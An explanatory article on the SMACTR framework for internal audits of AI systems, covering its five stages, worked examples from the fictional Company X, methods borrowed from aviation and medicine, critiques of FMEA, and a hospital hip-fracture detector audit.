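# The SMACTR framework for internal audits of AI systems (Raji, Smart et al., 2020)

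## What an internal audit of an AI system is, and why the authors proposed one

In an internal audit of an AI system, employees of the organisation building the system check it and its development against a standard the organisation has declared. Firms in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals have long audited their own work this way. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a procedure for auditing AI systems internally before launch. Its five stages are Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection, and their initials give the framework its name, SMACTR.

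The paper proposes a way for technology companies to check themselves, and eight of its nine authors worked at one of the largest, Google. The exception was Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who did the work as a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include Google. The paper is not the Partnership's official position, according to a footnote on its first page. Raji and Andrew Smart, who are listed first, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Parker Barnes, Timnit Gebru, Ben Hutchinson, Margaret Mitchell, Jamila Smith-Loud, Daniel Theron and Rebecca White. They presented the paper at FAT*, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (now FAccT), which met in Barcelona from 27 to 30 January 2020.

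### The accountability gap

The "accountability gap" in the paper's title is a lack of anyone who can answer for the harm an AI system does. Raji and colleagues never define it formally, but they write that before launch, the people building a system struggle to foresee how it could hurt someone. After launch, a problem can be hard or impossible to trace to its source, and the records that might help are often scattered across several teams or were never written.

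Until then, most public scrutiny of AI products had come from outsiders. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. (Gebru later co-wrote the SMACTR paper.) They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test faces and 86.2% of another, so they assembled a new set balanced by gender and skin type. On that set, the programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

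Raji and colleagues see two limits in audits like *Gender Shades*. The first is that they tend to happen after a system is in use and has already harmed people. *Gender Shades*, for example, tested programs that were already commercial products. The second is that outside auditors can send inputs to a model, for instance through its API (the interface through which other software queries it), and record the outputs, but companies often guard training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets. The error rates in *Gender Shades* therefore do not show which decisions inside the companies produced them.

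Outside auditors don't always face these two limits, though. The US Food and Drug Administration can examine a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed audit schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to children's toys, and found that all of them gave auditors some access to confidential records or premises. Third parties who examine AI products have found access harder to get. The 2020 paper describes an uninvited auditor without legal powers, which was the usual position of people who audited AI from outside.

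Unlike outside auditors, a company's own audit team can read the training data and interview the engineers while the design is still changing. Raji and colleagues want the team's findings to inform even the decision whether to abandon a product because its risks outweigh its benefits. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, because they expect outside auditors to use the audit documents later. They write that an audit is necessarily "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and they consider the slowness a benefit in an industry that ships products quickly.

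### What makes a check an audit

Raji and colleagues define accountability as being "responsible or answerable for a system", including its behaviour and its possible effects. An algorithm is neither a moral nor a legal agent, so it cannot be accountable, but the organisation behind it can be, through governance. They use the definition of governance in a draft international standard, ISO 37000: the system that directs and controls an organisation and holds it to its core purpose over the long term. They argue that if responsible development is a core purpose of a company that makes AI, the company should have a governance system that holds the whole organisation to that purpose. This argument does not cover companies that see their purpose differently.

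Raji, Smart et al. take their definition of an audit from the engineering association IEEE (2008), whose standard for software reviews describes it as an "independent evaluation of conformance". Someone compares software, and the work that went into it, with the applicable regulations, standards, plans and procedures. IEEE made the standard inactive in November 2019, two months before the Barcelona conference, but the definition is still usable. The standard doesn't specify how to decide whether an audit is necessary or what should happen to the results. SMACTR doesn't specify how to choose which systems to audit either. Raji, Smart et al. call that choice equally important but leave it to others.

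To check "conformance," auditors need something to compare the system with. They can determine whether it does what the company said it would, but they can't determine whether it is good until someone specifies what "good" means.

It is hard to call internal auditors independent when the company they audit pays their salaries. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues, including Raji, require only that the auditors or the audit process be adequately separate from the engineering of the system, and they accept that everyone involved may work for the same company. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) describes internal auditing as independent by definition. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) sets a stricter test, explaining independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to work without bias. A team in a separate department would satisfy Birhane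 and colleagues, but if its budget depends on the executive whose product it is auditing, that should trouble the IIA. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest with the target of the audit" and that objectivity is hard to maintain. Whether any team inside a company can pass the stricter test depends on how companies treat such teams.

### Employees, contractors and outsiders

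*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contract with the company carry out third-party audits. SMACTR is a procedure for first-party audits. The paper gives Google's Ethical AI and Responsible Innovation group as an example of a first-party auditor. Its second-party examples include ORCAA, a consultancy that audited HireVue's hiring software. Its third-party examples include the newsroom ProPublica, which analysed a score that predicts reoffending and found that it more often falsely flagged Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

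Writers on the subject agree that a company's employees are internal auditors, and they nearly agree that outsiders are external ones. They disagree about contractors. Birhane and colleagues count a hired firm as an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts the same firm as external.

| Who does the audit | *Who Audits the Auditors?* | Birhane and colleagues | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
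|---|---|---|---|
| The company's employees | first-party | internal | internal |
| A firm the company hires | second-party | internal | external |
| Someone with no contract with the company | third-party | external | third-party |

The labels matter to companies that want to advertise an audit. Pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, engaged researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. After the study appeared at FAccT, the company marketed it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that many members of the conference community objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it. It is simplest to call an audit internal when employees do it and external when anyone else does, and to say who is paying.

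### Reliability, ethics review and the audit

An audit can find harms that engineers' pre-release product tests miss. Raji and colleagues give the example of a power plant, which can generate electricity for years without a fault while polluting its surroundings. An inspector who checked only the plant's electricity output would miss the pollution.

For example, suppose a face classifier gets 1% of lighter-skinned faces wrong and 20% of darker-skinned ones. Buolamwini and Gebru found that 86.2% of the faces in one standard test set were lighter-skinned. On that set, the classifier's overall error would be 0.862 × 1% + 0.138 × 20%, or about 3.6%. An engineer with a target of 95% accuracy would release it. An auditor applying a principle against unfair bias would have to flag the 20% error rate, provided that someone had split the results by skin type.

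Raji and colleagues say internal audits and quality assurance have similar goals, and they would let a company build the audit into its existing testing workflow. But they want the audit to keep a separate purpose. Auditors judge a system by social benefit and declared values, while a testing team looks at accuracy or profit.

An ethics review is narrower than an audit, and in SMACTR it is one document among many. Near the start of the audit, a board with a wide range of viewpoints considers whom a proposed system is likely to affect, and how, and whether the idea fits the company's values. The board is modeled on those that protect human subjects in biomedical research. At this stage, the reviewers work mainly from the proposal and barely examine the system itself. The auditors later collect records and run tests, so they can also catch problems that arose during development, even if the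 proposal looked sound.

### A company's own principles as the standard

Conformance has to be judged against a standard, and in 2020 the ethics of AI had no formal standard that applied everywhere. Raji and colleagues used AI principles instead, which are public statements committing an organisation to things such as fairness, privacy or human control. The paper cites a count by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had found at least 63 public-private initiatives with such statements. In a later version of his article, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt raised the figure to at least 84.

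Mittelstadt argued that a promise to make AI fair can win wide agreement without resolving disagreements about what fairness requires, because people can hold conflicting ideas of "fairness" or "dignity" in good faith. Medicine also works from broad principles, but doctors turn them into rules for practice through licensing schemes, ethics committees and a long record of hard cases. AI developers, he argued, had no proven method for doing this. Agreement on a principle also does not extend to the technical requirements that someone derives from it, so each step of the derivation needs its own justification.

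Raji and colleagues cite and accept this criticism, but they still use the principles as a "North Star" because companies were already using such statements to define their ethical priorities and nothing more formal was available. An audit might also provide some of the translation into practice that Mittelstadt found missing. The authors treat a risk as a way of failing to meet a principle, so the audit team has to work out how the particular product could fall short of a principle like "fairness".

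That leaves much to the auditors' judgment. Raji and colleagues ask how close a classifier's error rates for different groups must be for the system to count as fair. They don't give a threshold, but they suggest that the field could develop tolerable limits, as safety engineers have. Until it does, an audit team has to set part of the standard it applies.

The company can also rewrite the standard. In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, Google drew up principles in which it pledged not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to the privacy group EPIC in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It removed those pledges on 4 February 2025, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). An auditor using the 2018 text would have had to fail a weapons project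 that an auditor using the 2025 text might pass. A company that writes its own principles can also overlook the people its products affect. Raji, Xu and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers naturally focus on the police who use it, though residents of the monitored areas may want something else.

Because the standard is so soft, the audit depends heavily on procedure, which is part of the case for a fixed framework. Raji and colleagues appeal to procedural justice, the idea that a fair and thorough process makes its outcome legitimate. They cite surveys of tax compliance in several countries, which found that a fixed and vetted audit method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results and pay in full. The parallel is imperfect because tax inspectors, unlike internal auditors, come from outside the company and have legal authority to demand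 payment.

NIST, the US standards agency, holds an August 2021 copy of Raji and colleagues' paper, apparently as a response to its request for information on what became its AI Risk Management Framework. According to VentureBeat, Raji was already a fellow at the AI Now Institute by the week of the conference. The institute was warier in 2023, when it listed Google's framework among the signs that the technology industry was taking the lead in AI auditing for strategic reasons.

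## The five stages and the documents each one produces

Raji and colleagues explain the five stages through an imaginary consultancy, Company X, that builds custom AI systems. Company X has five AI principles, paraphrased from a survey of the most common ones: transparency; justice, fairness and non-discrimination; safety and non-maleficence (doing no harm); responsibility and accountability; and privacy. It applies SMACTR to projects for two fictional clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc. runs photo booths and wants a smile detector to trigger the cameras. The other client wants a tool that screens for child abuse, similar to real tools that researchers and journalists had already examined at length.

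The auditors write most of the documents. The product and engineering teams supply records they should already have been keeping, and they work with the auditors to write the plan for fixing problems.

| Stage | Documents | Who writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Statement of AI principles; product requirements document | Product and engineering teams |
| Scoping | Ethical review; social impact assessment | Auditors |
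| Mapping | Stakeholder map and contact list; maps of the system and its development; review of past records; interview findings | Auditors |
| Artifact Collection | Model card; datasheet | Product and engineering teams |
| Artifact Collection | Checklist of required records | Auditors |
| Testing | Test results; ethical risk analysis chart | Auditors |
| Reflection | Final risk analysis; summary report | Auditors |
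| Reflection | Risk mitigation plan | Auditors and engineers together |
| Reflection | Algorithmic design history file | A collection of documents from both sides |

### Scoping

The auditors begin with the product requirements document, in which the product team describes what the system should do. They establish why the client wants the system and what effect it should have, and they confirm which principles it has to meet. They also look for similar systems elsewhere in the company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries, because problems with those systems may also arise in this one. They hardly interact with the system itself at this stage.

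The ethics board then writes up its view of the proposal. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers build systems on assumptions they may not know they hold. To bring these assumptions out, they suggest that reviewers give a first opinion and then say whether they might have reason to regret it later.

The board draws on a social impact assessment, in which the auditors list how the system might help or harm people's lives, including their health, property, communities and political systems. They also judge how much the setting would worsen each harm. A 5 percent error rate that is a nuisance in a photo booth could be catastrophic in a child-welfare office.

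Company X's auditors expect the smile detector to do little harm beyond inconveniencing or dissatisfying customers and excluding some of them. They are far more worried about the screening tool, because a bad model could contribute to a child's death or break up a family. They also have more to consider with this tool, since there are many ways to approach the problem and to fit a model into the surrounding work.

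### Mapping

Next, before any testing, the auditors find out who is building the system and how. They draw up a stakeholder map that lists the people involved and what each contributes, so that a later investigator knows whom to ask about a decision. They also chart the development process and the system's components, which is especially useful when a product combines several models. Finally, they read any surviving records from earlier versions.

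The auditors also interview people close to the development work. Raji and colleagues borrow this approach from ethnography, the study of a group from close quarters. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they reason that in a complex project, each team can make a choice that is right for its own part of the work, and the choices can still combine into a failure. For example, one team might pick a dataset because it is large, while another sets a single target for overall accuracy. Neither would notice that the product works badly for a group that is rare in the data.

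Interviewers should listen for what the team's metrics leave out. For instance, deciding whether to tolerate more false alarms or more missed cases requires stating whose values apply and what those values are.

The auditors use this information to begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences. For the screening tool, both kinds of error threaten the safety principle. False alarms overwhelm the staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. Unless the developers improve the model itself, making the tool more sensitive will reduce missed cases but increase false alarms.

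The smile detector now looks more harmful than it did during Scoping. The auditors had expected the photo booth to exclude some customers, and they now know that it fails more often for people with autism, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and people who want a different sort of photograph.

### Artifact Collection

The auditors then gather the records that development should have produced, using a checklist to see what is missing. The checklist also lets them judge the development process, because a team that skipped a required step will have no document for that step.

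Two of the records, the model card and the datasheet, are short standard documents. A model card describes how developers built a trained model, what they assumed, which uses they had in mind, and how the model behaves for different groups of people. A datasheet answers similar questions about a dataset, such as how the data were collected, whether the collection had an ethical review, and whether the data relate to people. The name comes from the electronics industry, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Ideally the product team writes both documents while developing the system.

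Product teams often haven't kept the records an audit needs. Raji and colleagues note that auditors can sometimes make the team write the missing records, or can write them themselves. That keeps the audit moving, but the resulting documents are weaker evidence. If an engineer writes a model card a week before the audit, it contains what she remembers and is willing to say. An auditor who writes the card later has to assess his own work.

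Even so, employees are far better placed than outsiders to carry out Mapping and Artifact Collection. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the social network from outside, using part of its code. The auditors had no engineers to question and could not see undisclosed settings, so they listed the questions they could not answer, which internal auditors would have resolved during those two stages.

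For the smile detector, Raji and colleagues reuse the sample model card from the paper that introduced model cards. The auditors see from the card that someone might misuse the detector by taking a smile as proof that a person is happy. The datasheet covers CelebA, the 202,599 labelled face images that Company X uses to build the detector. Raji and colleagues report that the set looks balanced by gender (58.1% female, 42% male) but skewed by age, with 77.8% of the faces aged 45 or under. They also report a skew by skin tone, with 14.2% of the faces lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned.

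The skin-tone figures are reversed. Raji and colleagues cite *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), whose table lists CelebA as 14.2% darker and 85.8% lighter. The age and gender figures match. Merler and colleagues warn that "darker" and "lighter" don't mean the same thing across the eight datasets in their table, so comparisons between datasets are rough, but the darker group is clearly the minority in CelebA.

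Despite the slip, the example still shows that the data are skewed and that the team should add faces from under-represented groups. But the slip would lead the team to add the wrong faces. If Company X used the printed figures to balance CelebA, it would believe it had about 28,800 lighter-skinned faces and 173,800 darker-skinned ones, and would add about 145,000 lighter-skinned faces. This would worsen the skew, reducing the real share of darker-skinned faces from 14.2% to about 8%.

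### Testing

Auditors do most of their own testing in the fourth stage. They start from the failures they ranked highest in the FMEA and also read the collected documents for signs that the system may violate a principle. Raji and colleagues prescribe no fixed set of tests because products differ so much.

The auditors' main method is adversarial testing, in which they feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers often use the term for fooling a classifier by changing an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Raji and colleagues use it more broadly to include ordinary inputs that could produce a harmful output. They recommend testing combinations of characteristics, because a system can treat people with a combination worse than its treatment of each characteristic would suggest. Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates for darker-skinned women are an example.

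Company X's auditors try to cause errors in the smile detector with counterfactual examples, such as the same face with one feature altered. They run the screening tool on a varied selection of profiles and look at details that correlate with race or socioeconomic status. If two profiles differed only in the family's neighbourhood but had very different scores, the auditors would suspect that the model had learned to treat poverty or race as a sign of abuse.

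The auditors then enter each risk in the ethical risk analysis chart. They estimate its likelihood from how often the failure occurred in testing, and its severity from the earlier social impact assessment and interviews. They combine the two to rank the risk as high, mid or low. They can identify some risks without testing. For example, both projects endanger the privacy principle because one uses children's records and the other uses faces, which are biometric data.

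A row for the smile detector might look like this, with invented numbers. The auditors show the detector 200 smiling faces with lighter skin and 200 with darker skin. It misses 6 of the lighter-skinned faces (3%) and 30 of the darker-skinned ones (15%).

| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Rank | Principle at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth does not respond when a darker-skinned customer smiles | High: 30 misses in 200 | Low: the customer loses a photograph | Mid | Justice, fairness and non-discrimination |

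The "mid" ranking is a judgement call. Raji and colleagues say that likely and dangerous failures come first, but they don't say how to rank a failure that is likely but mild, or one that is rare but severe. If the screening tool in rare cases cleared a child who was in mortal danger, auditors who weighted likelihood and severity equally would rank that failure "mid", the same as the missed smile, while those who let severity decide would rank it "high". A company that wanted comparable audits would have to write its own ranking rule before filling in the chart.

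One could also dispute the "low" rating for severity. A lost photograph is trivial, but a machine that regularly fails to respond to customers with darker skin is also insulting to them, and an auditor who had interviewed some of them might rate the severity "mid". The severity ratings therefore depend on whom the auditors consulted in the first two stages.

### Reflection

In the last stage, the auditors compare the test results with the expectations from Scoping and identify the principles that a launch would put at risk. They update the FMEA into a final risk analysis, which has to cover how people will actually use the system. Users may not share the designers' idealised picture of the system, and they may use it on people unlike those in the training data or for a purpose nobody planned. Raji and colleagues cite research that found large gaps between the intended and actual uses of algorithms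 in criminal justice and web journalism.

The auditors and engineers then agree on a mitigation plan. Company X could train a new version of the smile detector on data that includes more of the people CelebA under-represents. It could address the worry about emotion by treating a smile only as a good pose for a photograph. It could also change the booth to keep the automatic trigger off by default, require customers to give permission on the screen before it comes on, and display a notice explaining how the company stores face data. Raji and colleagues write that Company X "could be confident to greenlight" the product once it has met these conditions.

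Making smile detection opt-in reduces the harm from the detector's errors, though it doesn't make the detector more accurate for anyone. A customer whose smile the model misses no longer faces a booth that uses smile detection by default. An engineer who looked only at the model would have overlooked this remedy.

The screening tool has no such easy fix. Raji and colleagues write that Company X may stall or even cancel the project while it looks further into the ethics of the idea. The company would also have to ask whether its team can carry out the mitigation plan that such a dangerous setting demands.

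All these documents go into an algorithmic design history file, adapted from a record that medical-device makers keep. A later reader should be able to use the file to reconstruct the main decisions in the product's development. It should also point to evidence that the developers followed the company's values and that the benefits outweigh the known risks. The auditors condense the file into a summary report, which readers can check against the ethical objectives.

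### What the procedure leaves open

A company that adopts SMACTR still has to choose which systems to audit, depending on its industry, the case and the audit team's resources, and it can run a lighter version where it sees fit. Raji and colleagues' example suggests why this choice matters. A company short of auditors would audit the child-abuse tool and skip the smile detector, so it would never learn that the booth doesn't respond to some customers.

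The lack of a threshold for unequal error rates becomes a practical problem at the end of the audit. Suppose Company X retrains the smile detector, and it now misses 8% of darker-skinned customers' smiles and still misses 3% of lighter-skinned customers'. This is an improvement, but the auditors have no rule for deciding whether it is enough. The mitigation plan should reduce risk "to the extent reasonably practicable", and somebody at Company X has to decide what is practicable. The conditions for the go-ahead include more diverse data but no target for error rates, so Company X could meet them all and still launch a detector that misses darker-skinned customers' smiles more often.

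Raji and colleagues also don't name anyone who can stop a launch. The launch decision comes after the five stages, once the auditors have presented their findings to the leadership and the product team. The auditors and the leadership "can" review the mitigation plan to inform that decision, but Raji and colleagues don't require the company to wait for this review or give the auditors a veto. They say that the child-abuse project may be cancelled, but they don't say who would cancel it, which at a consultancy would mean turning away a paying client.

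Raji and colleagues call SMACTR "a validated and transparently outlined procedure". The outline is transparent, since they supplemented the paper with a worked example for the photo booth and templates for most of the documents. But it is hard to see what they mean by "validated", because Company X and both of its clients are fictional and the paper reports no audit of a real product. They also note that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI at production scale. The examples show that a team could follow the steps, but Raji and colleagues invented the audit findings.

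In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) scored thirteen frameworks for auditing AI from 0 to 5 on governance, operations (mainly how they collect evidence) and audit method. They grouped SMACTR with two other frameworks that typically earned a 2 for audit method, the level they call a "repeatable audit workflow", because all three define the stages, roles and required documents. They gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework a 0 on this measure because it offers a vocabulary for risk but no way to turn measurements into an audit finding.

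SMACTR's group scored only 1 or 2 on operations. Its evidence consists of datasheets, PDFs and reports that people write by hand, and Lupo and colleagues want evidence that software can collect and check continuously. They argue that people cannot audit AI agents one document at a time when an agent may exist for only seconds. Their scale favours the kind of framework they were building, which they rated at level 4, and none of the thirteen reached that level on all three measures. But their complaint applies to SMACTR, whose test results describe a system as it was on the day of the audit. Raji and colleagues also recommend adversarial testing after launch, but don't say who should do it or how often. Lupo and colleagues based the 2 for audit method on how fully the steps are specified, and did not examine whether auditors who follow them find the harms they are looking for.

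## Methods taken from aviation, medicine and finance, and a hospital test of them

Raji and colleagues expect SMACTR to work because similar methods have worked in other industries. Aircraft and medical devices became much safer as engineers documented their work in ways that auditors could check, and financial audits let shareholders and regulators hold managers to account. AI developers also build complicated products that can hurt people who had no say in the design, so the same methods should work for AI too.

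Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one accident per two million commercial flights, and a standard for critical aircraft systems that allows at most one failure in a billion hours of use. They credit aviation's safety record to manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators working together for many years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from manufacturers' own audits.

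### What SMACTR borrows

SMACTR takes checklists, traceability and FMEA from aviation. A checklist reminds designers of questions and unusual cases they might skip. People can fill one in without thinking, so Raji and colleagues advise asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk instead of ticking "yes". Traceability means recording where each requirement came from and how the design meets it, so an investigator can work back from a faulty part to the decision behind it.

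SMACTR takes the idea of intended use from medical device regulation. US law requires device makers to follow "design controls", documented procedures for ensuring that the finished product suits its intended use and that the maker has reduced the foreseeable risks. The intended use determines how strict the controls are, and devices range from tongue depressors in the lowest risk class to deep brain implants in the highest. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm could identify either cats or tumours, with very different risks. Device makers also watch for safety problems after the device goes on sale, and they have to keep updating the risk assessment in the design history file as they discover new risks. SMACTR adopts the file but not the duty to keep updating the risk assessment.

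SMACTR's provision for auditors to have access to people and records comes from finance. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept using manual procedures, working "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new law against corrupt practices pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors increasingly had to examine the systems themselves. Internal auditors in finance now typically have unrestricted access to staff, records and outsourced operations. But Raji and colleagues acknowledge that auditing lagged behind the automation of markets, and that critics have faulted governance based only on risk for failing to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

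### How small risks add up

Raji and colleagues argue that even aviation's tiny failure rates are never good enough, because small risks accumulate. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing catastrophically in any given hour, independently of the other hours. It survives n hours with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 0.1% over a million hours, 63% over a billion and 99.995% over ten billion.

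*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* cites the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, two results in probability theory. The relevant one applies to an endless series of independent events. If their probabilities add up to infinity, infinitely many of them will happen with probability one. The lemma therefore guarantees disaster only if the hourly risks add up to infinity and the hours are independent.

Engineers can prevent the first condition from holding. A fleet that flies ten million hours a year at p = 10⁻⁹ has a 1% chance of catastrophe in the first year. If nothing improves, the chance over a century is 63%. If engineers halve the hourly risk every year, the chance over all future time is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. This supports the paper's practical advice to keep reducing risk instead of settling for a standard.

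With AI, it is harder to assume that failures in different hours of use are independent. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model contains a flaw that could cause a disaster, and nothing else could cause one. The chance of disaster then never exceeds 1 in 1,000, however long the model runs. But if the flaw exists and ordinary inputs trigger it, the disaster could come in the first week. Whether someone finds the flaw before launch therefore matters more than how many hours the system runs. This is a better argument for SMACTR than the argument that risk accumulates with use.

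### Where AI differs from aircraft

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises the SMACTR paper for overlooking the difference between how hardware and software fail. Hardware parts fail at random, for instance when radiation damages a component, and engineers have measured how often they do. Software fails systematically, because a fault in the design produces the same failure until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that FMEA suits only random failures. FMEA also examines components one at a time, so it can miss harm that arises when working components interact. She recommends starting from methods that cover the whole system, such as the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, and defining the conditions in which an AI system is supposed to work before listing its hazards.

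Khlaaf's objection is strongest where auditors use FMEA to estimate how often something will go wrong. SMACTR's likelihood ratings come from adversarial testing, and a high failure rate on inputs chosen to cause failures is weak evidence of the rate among ordinary users. The objection is weaker where auditors use FMEA only to list what might go wrong, and SMACTR supplements that list with interviews about how teams' decisions interact. Her own method also ranks hazards by probability and severity, and she leaves the question of how to estimate probability to future research.

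Raji and colleagues raise other differences themselves. Aircraft and device makers write detailed requirements and then verify that the product meets them. AI teams work in fast cycles and may never write the requirements down, which would leave an auditor with nothing to trace a fault back to. Changing one part of a model can also affect all of its behaviour, a problem that software engineers call "Change Anything Change Everything". If Company X added darker-skinned faces to the smile detector's training data, the detector might get worse at recognising some other group, so the auditors would have to repeat even the tests it had already passed. Raji and colleagues suggest documenting the model's purpose and data more explicitly, which would help auditors spot hazards earlier but wouldn't make the effects of a change easier to isolate.

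The older industries also have regulators. Raji and colleagues concede that internal audits there are "only one important aspect of a broader system" of required checks. Federal law requires device makers to keep a design history file, while Company X does so voluntarily.

### Whether AI teams can use FMEA

In a standard FMEA, analysts take each function of a product, or each step in making it, and record the possible failures, their causes and effects, and how someone would notice them. They rate severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The detection rating has to be higher for failures that are harder to notice, because otherwise being hard to notice would lower a failure's priority number. The analysts then recommend remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

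In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), including Andrew Smart of the SMACTR paper, asked 30 practitioners at six companies whether they could use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The participants all worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, but none had expertise in safety engineering. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining FMEA with the example of a car tyre and about ten discussing it with participants. The interviewer did the same for System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method that maps how the parts of a system, including people, control one another.

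The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a useful structure, but they foresaw trouble at almost every step of an FMEA. A large model's functions are hard to list because its abilities have no clear internal boundaries. The likelihood of a social harm is also hard to rate, and one researcher said you may not know whether it is 10% or 90%. Several participants noted that FMEA has no step for considering how people will use the system. A product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". These are first impressions, so they are better evidence of the obstacles inside companies than of how well FMEA works.

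In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, again including Smart, tried both methods on software that generates images from text. They examined how developers prepare training data, how the model fits with other models in a product, and how artists use that product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Without modifying either method, they found social and ethical failures as well as technical ones, which counts against Khlaaf's view that hardware methods can't uncover such harms. But they had first interviewed eight developers and evaluators and held workshops with 15 artists, where they presented a list of known harms. They didn't check what the same people would have found by discussing the product without FMEA.

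Hong (2025) reports in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that developers of machine-learning products rarely use either method, and attributes this to the shortage of safety experts and the labour involved. Hong proposes having language models do part of an STPA while people oversee the critical steps.

### The medical algorithmic audit

The best-documented use of SMACTR is in medicine. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) kept the five stages but changed what happens in them. They judge a system mainly by patient safety and the fair distribution of care, rather than by a company's principles. Scoping consists of stating the system's intended use and intended effect on health care, without a separate ethics review or social impact assessment. They also divide the work between developers, who can alter the model, and hospitals, which usually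 can't but can restrict its use.

Because SMACTR lacks thresholds, Liu and colleagues also suggest that a hospital and the other parties agree in advance on a minimum level of performance. The hospital would withdraw the system at once if its performance fell below that level. Medical devices already have such "hard stop" rules.

In the FMEA for the hip-fracture audit described below, the auditors rated severity and frequency from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone, and a frequency of 1 meant it would happen at most once in six months. They did not rate detection because hospital staff would struggle to notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have had the same rating.

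Liu and colleagues say that auditors should combine the ratings but don't say how. If auditors multiply them, a failure with severity 4 and frequency 1 scores 4, the same as one with severity 2 and frequency 2. So a rare, deadly error can tie with a milder, more frequent one, as in Company X's chart. This happens because multiplication treats the ratings as measured quantities, although nobody has shown that a severity of 4 is exactly twice as bad as a severity of 2. Liu and colleagues warn that the combined score doesn't measure safety, and that auditors shouldn't set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable.

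Engineers in other fields have also tried to make the ratings less subjective. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes several attempts, including one in which researchers trained models on 1,532 recorded failures to predict the ratings. That could make the ratings more consistent, but a hospital with a new kind of AI system has no such failure records to train a model on.

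### The hip-fracture detector

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues applied the medical version to a detector they had built to find hip fractures in X-rays of emergency patients. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 4,861 of which showed fractures.

The researchers first compared the detector with five radiologists on 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For the detector, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The detector had an AUC of 0.994, and the radiologists had 0.969. At the cut-off the researchers had chosen, the detector missed nine of the 200 fractures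 and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

They then tested the detector on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC was still 0.980, meaning the detector was still good at ranking images by how likely they were to show a fracture. But sensitivity, the share of fractures it caught, fell from 95.5% to 75.0% because the cut-off chosen in Adelaide was wrong for Stanford. The researchers could bring sensitivity back above 95% by lowering the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.0001, but this produced more false alarms. They wrote that the original cut-off would have made the detector clinically unusable at Stanford. They found the problem through external validation, meaning a test on another institution's data, and would have found it without an audit.

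The audit found a different problem. The researchers wrote an FMEA and compared the detector's performance across ages, sexes and types of fracture, but saw nothing clearly abnormal. A radiologist then looked at every error in the 400 images and noticed that several involved unusual bones. The team searched the whole set and found six images showing severe deformities or Paget's disease, which distorts bone. The detector was wrong on half of these six images.

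That is three errors in six images, so the true rate for such patients could plausibly be from about 12% to 88%. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the team had chosen this group in advance, because ten errors scattered at random among the 400 images would put three or more in a given group of six only about once in 4,600 tries. But the team chose the group after seeing the errors, and anyone who looks through ten errors for something in common has many chances to find a coincidence. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that the audit is meant to discover possible failures, not to prove them statistically. That is reasonable as long as someone follows up. The 400 images came from a set of 4,577, so the team could have looked for more abnormal bones in the rest, though a radiologist would have had to label them.

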